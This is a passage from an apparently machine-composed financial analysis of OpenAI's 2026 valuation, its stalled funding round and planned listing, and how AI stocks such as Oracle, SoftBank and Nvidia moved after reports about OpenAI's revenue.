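| September | $30 billion sought | $1.4 trillion | 28 | 20 |
| Since the end of October | Up to $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion | 25 | 18 |

In March, investors valued OpenAI at roughly 34 times its run rate of about $25 billion (own calculation). Relative to the run rate, its shares had become cheaper by the autumn, although the valuation had risen by almost half.

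Sources disagree on whether the $1.25 trillion valuation includes the new money. HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) cites the FT for a post-money figure, while AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026) treats it as pre-money. Because the round would add at most $20 billion, the valuation is about 25 times the revenue run rate in both cases.

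### Reading the ratio

A ratio of 25 means that buyers pay the equivalent of 25 years of revenue at the current pace. They would pay that much only if they expected revenue to grow enormously and a good part of it to become profit.

The growth needed to justify OpenAI's price depends on what the company would be worth once mature. Suppose that by the end of 2030 it has a 25% profit margin and its shares trade at 25 times annual profit, and that investors want a 10% annual return until then. At a price of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would need about $293 billion in revenue in 2030. At $1.4 trillion, it would need $328 billion, nearly all of the $350 billion it projects (own calculations). Selling more shares to cover the cash outflow would raise both amounts, because today's investors would own a smaller part of the company.

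The choice between $50 billion and $70 billion matters more for the valuation than for the costs. An investor willing to pay 20 times the run rate would have valued OpenAI at $1.4 trillion using the higher figure and $1.0 trillion using the lower one (own calculation). The valuation fell by only 11%, so investors were evidently not applying a fixed ratio, or those in the talks had already known the lower figure.

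Anthropic's listing valued it at $1.5 trillion, about 18.5 times its October run rate, or 20 times excluding its partners' cut from the run rate. At those ratios OpenAI would be worth between $930 billion and $1.0 trillion (own calculations), more than in March but well below $1.25 trillion. A buyer at $1.25 trillion has to believe that OpenAI will grow faster than Anthropic or eventually earn more on each dollar of sales.

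### The funding round and the planned listing

OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 and at first expected to list its shares that year. According to 鲍, Altman said in September that it was not a sensible time to list, partly because of the continuing controversy over AI safety. Sources quoted by Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, called the private funding round an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing.

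The round went badly from late October. HedgeCo.Net reports that OpenAI set a Friday deadline for commitments and that some investors reduced theirs. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, attributes the smaller target to a heavy sell-off in AI shares. 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026) also mentions growing worry over the industry's spending.

OpenAI had received about $11 billion by Friday, 6 November. The investment firms Coatue and T. Rowe Price contributed to this first payment, and 凤凰网 lists SoftBank, Sequoia, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz among the other investors in the round. People close to the talks expected the rest of the money within weeks.

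It had not arrived by 1 December, when the FT reported that OpenAI had extended the period for commitments. OpenAI had also hoped to sell shares to wealthy individuals, but one financial adviser told the FT that none of their clients were interested and that existing investors had faced "lots of arm twisting", according to Faisal. Two investors thought OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

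The missing $9 billion is small beside OpenAI's spending. At a cash burn of $45 billion a year, it would cover two to three months, and the whole $20 billion would cover a little over five (own calculations). The difficulty of raising it matters more as a warning, because the plan to 2030 requires several times as much. *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (The News International, 2026) reports that the FT ranks the ability to raise cash as investors' main concern after the valuation itself.

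### Whether the growth justifies the spending

OpenAI's defenders can point to third-quarter revenue, which Dina reports was almost three times as high as a year earlier. The company told the FT that it had 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying customers. 金融界 puts the paying share at 8.5%, slightly higher than in the second quarter, which still leaves many users to convert or show advertisements to. OpenAI also has enough cash to last at least a year and a half without raising more money, consistent with Friar describing it in early October as well capitalized. It has to order capacity years before it can sell it, so spending ahead of revenue is normal for this business.

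Skeptics can accept all of this and still doubt the plan. OpenAI has never taken in more than about $4 billion a month, but its projections require an average of about $29 billion a month in 2030 (own calculations). Its free users cost money to serve. Growth stopped in October, just after large price cuts, and investors hesitated over a funding round that would cover only a few months of spending.

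The cash reserves support the first argument for the next year or two, but not for the full $750 billion, which depends on revenue that OpenAI has so far only forecast and on investors who were harder to persuade in November than in March. The plan's risk depends mainly on what share of it OpenAI has already signed. If most of the later phases are optional, OpenAI can wait to see whether growth resumes and order less if it doesn't, but if they are binding, a year of weak sales would leave it with bills that its revenue and present cash could not cover. The prospectus should state the signed share, and investors will learn more about OpenAI's prospects from it than from another run rate.

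## Reading the fall in AI shares after the report

Shares in AI companies fell on 8 October 2026, the day the FT published its report on OpenAI's revenue. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 1.25% in its worst day since mid-August, according to Wheatley. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as oil price surges* (2026) reports that the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies, lost 0.47%, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies from many industries, gained 0.1%.

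Shares in many companies that supply the AI industry fell much further than the indexes. The table combines closing figures from Wheatley, 鲍 and Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 345 Points as OpenAI Revenue Woes Weigh on Tech Stocks*.

| Company | Business | Change on 8 October |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Optoelectronics | Optical parts for data centers | −13% |
| Coherent | Optical parts for data centers | −9.6% |
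| CoreWeave | Renting out computing for AI | −8% |
| Oracle | Software and cloud computing | −5.5% |
| Intel | Chips | −5.3% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −4.8% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −4% |
| AMD | Chips | −3.9% |
| Nvidia | Chips | −2.9% |

Not every AI share fell. Palantir, which sells data analysis software, rose 2% after Goldman Sachs raised its rating of the company, according to 凤凰网.

The selling reached Tokyo the next morning. 中国基金报's *日本股市跳水，芯片巨头集体走低* (2026) reports that the Nikkei 225 was down more than 1% in morning trading and the chipmakers Kioxia and Renesas were down more than 4%. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, was down more than 6%. The South Korean market was closed that day.

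### How OpenAI's revenue affects other companies

Oracle has one of the most direct links to OpenAI because it sells OpenAI computing capacity under long contracts. One analyst attributed about half of Oracle's backlog to OpenAI. Backlog is the value of signed contracts that a supplier has not yet delivered on, and it becomes revenue only if the customer can pay. If investors decided that OpenAI would pay a tenth less than it had agreed to, they would expect about 5% less from Oracle's total backlog (own calculation).

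The effect on Oracle's shares could be larger or smaller than that. Oracle has an older software business that doesn't depend on OpenAI. But it has to build data centers before OpenAI pays for using them, and it borrows to do so. Lenders have to be repaid whether or not OpenAI's sales grow, so shareholders bear any shortfall first.

OpenAI's data center suppliers buy Nvidia's chips and the optical parts that connect them. Equipment makers can be more sensitive to OpenAI's growth than the data center companies are, because their sales depend on data centers expanding. Suppose a cloud company has 100 machines and plans to add 50 to meet new demand. If it halves its growth forecast, it orders only 25. The cloud company's revenue still rises, but the equipment maker sells half as much as it had expected. This may partly explain why the optical companies fell furthest.

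SoftBank is linked to OpenAI through ownership, and EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026) puts its stake at about 13%. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth about $111 billion, more than half of SoftBank's own market value in early August. If OpenAI's value fell by a tenth, SoftBank would lose about 6% of its market value, roughly the size of the fall on the morning of 9 October (own calculations).

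In August SoftBank also took out a two-year, $10 billion loan secured on its OpenAI shares, according to 证券时报's *利空突袭，万亿巨头直线跳水，日本股市下挫* (2026). If the value of those shares drops sharply, SoftBank has to put up cash or repay early, and it could need that money when investors are least willing to provide it.

The remaining link is through expectations. Investors use OpenAI's run rate as a measure of demand for AI, so a lower figure can hurt a company that sells nothing to OpenAI. This link is the least certain, because customers who leave OpenAI may go to a rival that also needs computing. In April, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets, an analyst quoted in Catenaa's *ai stocks linked to openai drags us market down* thought Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and CoreWeave could all see some effect if OpenAI reduced its computing needs.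 But the same article notes that competition from companies such as Anthropic had helped suppliers like CoreWeave that have other customers.

### What else happened that day

Investors had reasons to sell before the FT published its report. About an hour before the New York market opened, *US-Börsen zur Eröffnung mit Abgaben erwartet* (2026), from the Austrian news agency APA, reported that traders expected losses. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100, an index of large Nasdaq companies, had set records earlier in the week, and some investors wanted to take their profits.

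Higher oil prices were another reason for the fall. The Atlantic had reported that the White House had asked for military options against Iran that could be carried out before the November elections. Brent crude, the international benchmark, closed 4.1% higher at $104.28 a barrel. Expensive oil raises costs for most companies and can push up inflation, which makes the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, more likely to raise interest rates.

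High bond yields, the annual returns buyers get from holding bonds, also worried investors. When safe government bonds pay more, investors pay less for profits that companies might earn many years from now, and much of the value of AI shares depends on such profits. Ross Mayfield, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, told CNBC that even a small further rise in long-term yields would put more downward pressure on shares, according to 凤凰网.

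However, yields ended the day lower. The 30-year yield reached a 24-year high during trading but closed about 0.06 percentage points down, and the 10-year yield fell by 0.05 points to 5.227%, according to Kiplinger. High yields help explain why investors were nervous in the morning, but not why technology shares fell further in the afternoon.

Two other pieces of AI news from the same period were also unrelated to OpenAI's revenue. 鲍 writes that OpenAI had recently postponed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it did not meet internal safety standards. On 6 October, the research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at only about $150 billion, a small fraction of what investors expected it to be worth when it listed.

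Journalists gave these causes different weight. During trading, dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Mostly Lower As Crude Oil Prices Spike* (2026) named only oil in its headline. After the close, the newswire Dow Jones (2026) named oil, the bond market and doubts about AI profits, while Kiplinger's headline named only OpenAI. Such headlines are reporters' quick judgments and rarely rest on measurements.

### Comparing prices before and after the report

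The usual way to measure the effect of news is to compare prices shortly before and after it comes out, then subtract the rest of the market's move over the same period. A shorter period contains less other news.

The indexes allow a rough version of this test. At 10:07 a.m. in New York, before the FT's report, APA's *US-Börsen eröffnen überwiegend etwas leichter* (2026) reported on all three indexes and attributed the losses to oil and bonds.

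| Index | Change from the previous close to 10:07 a.m. | Change from 10:07 a.m. to the close | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.63% | −0.63% | −1.25% |
| S&P 500 | −0.27% | −0.20% | −0.47% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −0.02% | +0.12% | +0.10% |

The middle column is this report's own calculation. It shows that half of the Nasdaq's 1.25% fall came before the OpenAI report, so that report can't have caused all of it.

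The report can explain only part of the full-day gap between technology and other shares. The Nasdaq was already 0.6 percentage points behind the Dow at 10:07 a.m., and it fell another 0.75 points behind after that (own calculation). The 0.75 points is a better estimate of the report's effect on the Nasdaq than the full-day gap.

The 0.75-point estimate could be too low or too high. Other news improved in the afternoon: President Trump wrote that the United States would not attack Iran before the elections, oil fell back from its high, and investors bought 30-year government bonds readily at an auction. Without the FT's report, technology shares might well have recovered some of their morning losses, in which case the report lowered them by more than 0.75 points. But some of the fall after 10:07 a.m. may have come before the FT published. Wheatley's account suggests that this part was small,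 since it says both indexes opened lower and then fell faster after the report.

The market outside technology was steady. Xinhua reports that six of the S&P 500's 11 industry sectors rose, with energy up 2.9% and makers of everyday consumer goods up 2.1%. Technology fell 1.78%. If technology companies make up about a third of the index's value, the other companies together rose by about 0.2% (own calculation). Some of the winners had their own news, such as PepsiCo's quarterly results, but oil or interest rates alone can't easily explain the pattern because they would normally have hurt a wider range of companies.

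The same reasoning can be used to estimate how much of Oracle's 5.5% fall came after the report. If its shares moved in line with the Nasdaq until 10:07 a.m., they lost about 0.6% before the report and 4.9% after it. If they fell twice as fast as the Nasdaq, they lost about 1.3% before and 4.3% after (own calculations). Either way, more than three-quarters of the fall came after 10:07 a.m. These estimates rest on assumptions about how Oracle traded that morning, and minute-by minute trading data would be much better evidence.

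Oracle also had its own problems. Wallstreetcn, the site that published 鲍's article, had reported on 7 October that another huge Oracle data center might be stranded for lack of electricity, and in September that an $18 billion AI loan for Oracle was selling poorly even at a discount. This news was already public, so it shouldn't have caused a sudden fall on 8 October, but it may have made investors quicker to sell when they heard that one of Oracle's largest customers had less revenue than they thought.

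### How unusual the falls were

AI shares often move by several percent in a day, and the falls of 8 October look less dramatic beside others that autumn. Choe (2026) reports in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* that Nvidia fell 3.4% and SoftBank 10.7% on 14 September. Nvidia's fall that day was larger than its fall after the FT's report. The September falls followed a weekend of news unrelated to OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development for safety reasons, and Altman had supported the idea and said OpenAI would probably delay its listing.

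SoftBank is especially volatile. 每日经济新闻's *软银集团股价跌幅扩大至6.1%* (2026) reported on the morning of 9 October that the shares were down 6.1%. The same page links to similar bulletins about falls of 6% in April and 8% and 7% on consecutive days in June, and a rise of 13.4% at the start of June. *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* (Kageyama, 2026) reports that the shares rose almost 14% on 10 November, and EconoTimes reports that they fell by as much as 16.58% during trading ten days later. A 6% fall in SoftBank is therefore weak evidence that something important has happened.

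On 8 October, most AI suppliers fell together while most other industries rose, and the losses grew even as the news about oil and bonds improved. This pattern is more informative than any single company's fall. It is reasonable to conclude that the report moved AI shares, probably by several percent for the companies closest to OpenAI, and the Nasdaq by somewhat less than 1%.

### The rise on 29 September

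Oracle's shares rose about 5.3% on 29 September, when Axios reported that OpenAI had a run rate of almost $70 billion. This fits the explanation that investors later sold Oracle because OpenAI's revenue was lower than they had thought.

The two moves almost cancel out. Ignoring any changes between the two days, $100 of Oracle shares would have risen to $105.30 on the first and fallen to $99.50 on the second (own calculation). This is what you would expect if investors had bid up Oracle's shares because of $20 billion of OpenAI revenue and then reversed the increase.

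Oracle's fall matched its earlier gain a little more closely than the news explains, though, because the October reports corrected only the dollar amount and confirmed OpenAI's growth of more than 70% in the quarter. Investors who had bought Oracle because of that growth still had that reason to own it. Either investors cared mainly about the dollar amount, or other news affected the share price on one of the two days. For example, OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, and a good new model could by itself have encouraged investors in its suppliers.

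### Whether a counting method should move a price

One objection to this account of the fall is that a share is worth the cash its owners can expect to receive, and counting revenue gross or net doesn't change how much cash OpenAI takes in or pays its suppliers. If the $70 billion was only the $50 billion counted gross, the report contained no news about the business, and prices shouldn't have fallen.

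That would be right if everyone had known what the $70 billion included. But readers compared it with the $40 billion reported for August, and would have concluded that OpenAI's run rate had risen by 75% in about six weeks. According to OpenAI's documents, it had risen by about 67% in two months (own calculations). Investors in listed companies, most of whom had no access to these documents, learned that OpenAI was 29% smaller than they had thought and growing somewhat more slowly.

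That is bad news for Oracle whichever explanation of the gap is correct, because either way OpenAI doesn't have the other $20 billion to pay its suppliers.

Investors had reason to mark Nvidia down, but by less than Oracle. If customers really did spend an extra $20 billion a year on OpenAI's models through Microsoft, Microsoft needs chips to serve them, and demand for chips is as strong as investors believed. If the $70 billion came from applying a growth rate to the wrong starting figure, some of that demand never existed. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely. Nvidia fell by about half as much as Oracle, which fits this argument but doesn't prove it, because AMD and Intel fell more than Nvidia even though the same reasoning applies to them.

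The correction also made other private companies' run rates harder to trust. Investors who are less sure of those figures can reasonably pay less for AI shares, even if their best estimate of demand hasn't changed.

The next day's trading is a test of whether investors had simply misunderstood. By the evening of 8 October, several outlets had attributed the gap to accounting, and 中国基金报 repeated this in its article on the Tokyo market. If this explanation had convinced investors they had overreacted, AI shares should have recovered more than the rest of the market.

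Technology shares don't appear to have made up their lost ground against the rest of the market on 9 October. The Nasdaq regained half of Thursday's loss, but the other indexes rose too. Index levels in APA's *US-Börsen wenig verändert im Frühhandel, Dow Jones +0,16%* (2026) imply that the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 each gained about 0.6% that day and the Dow about 0.8% (own calculations). The news about Iran is a more likely cause of the rise. AP's *U.S. futures are rising as crude prices retreat from recent gains* (2026) links the better mood that morning to falling oil prices and to Trump's mention of "productive discussions" with the country.

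### The following weeks

The gap between technology and other shares widened later in the month. By 23 October, the Nasdaq had closed at 25,955 and the S&P 500 at 7,624, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Fall as Brent Settles 3.1% Higher; Several AI Shares Gain* (2026). Since the 8 October close, the Nasdaq had fallen 4.6% and the S&P 500 1.8%, while the Dow had risen 1.9% (own calculations).

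It would be wrong to attribute this to the FT's report. Brent crude had risen to almost $117 a barrel by then, and EconoTimes describes investors weighing energy prices alongside the cost of financing AI expansion. One can measure a report's effect over a few hours with some confidence, but an estimate over two weeks means very little because it includes the effects of so much other news.

Even so, the longer decline probably made OpenAI's funding round harder, because a private company's asking price looks higher when listed AI shares fall.

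### The fall on 4 December

AI shares fell again on 4 December, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's run rate had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. South Korea's Kospi, which is heavily weighted toward chipmakers, lost 5.2%, and Japan's Nikkei lost 2.7%, according to a Guardian article quoted by Slashdot. The selling did not spread to London's FTSE 100, which has few companies directly exposed to AI.

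The December report was worse news than the October one because it showed that OpenAI had stopped growing. In October, investors had learned that the company was smaller than they thought but still growing fast. OpenAI's suppliers have multi-year contracts that depend on its revenue becoming several times as large, so a pause in growth threatens them more than a lower starting point does. Differences in how revenue is counted could not explain the pause, because both figures in the December report were about $50 billion.

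A larger fall in December would therefore make sense, and the Nikkei did lose more than it had in morning trading on 9 October. The Korean market was closed that day, so the Kospi can't be compared in the same way, but its 5.2% fall in December was well above the 3.3% it lost on 14 September, after the calls for a slowdown.

But Nvidia was also in the news. In November, Kageyama reported that an investigation concerning its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had revived worries about whether China had gained access to the company's chips. US senators then questioned Huang at a hearing on 3 December. Chris Beauchamp, chief market analyst at the trading platform IG, blamed both OpenAI's revenue and Huang's position when he said that "the foundations of the AI trade are now tottering again".

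The December fall is harder to interpret than the October one because both pieces of news on 4 December, about OpenAI and Nvidia, concerned AI. On 8 October, the main competing causes were oil and interest rates, which affect nearly every company, so comparing AI shares with the rest of the market helped to isolate the effect of the report. In December, the FTSE 100 held up, which shows that investors were worried about AI in particular, but not whether they were worried about OpenAI or Nvidia.

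Comparing AI companies with one another would help more. Bad news about OpenAI's revenue should hit Oracle and SoftBank hardest, while doubts about Nvidia's leadership should hit Nvidia and its suppliers, including the Korean makers of memory chips. The Kospi fell almost twice as much as the Nikkei, which could mean that the hearing mattered a good deal. It could also just reflect the weight of chipmakers in the Korean index, where Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix are the most influential shares.
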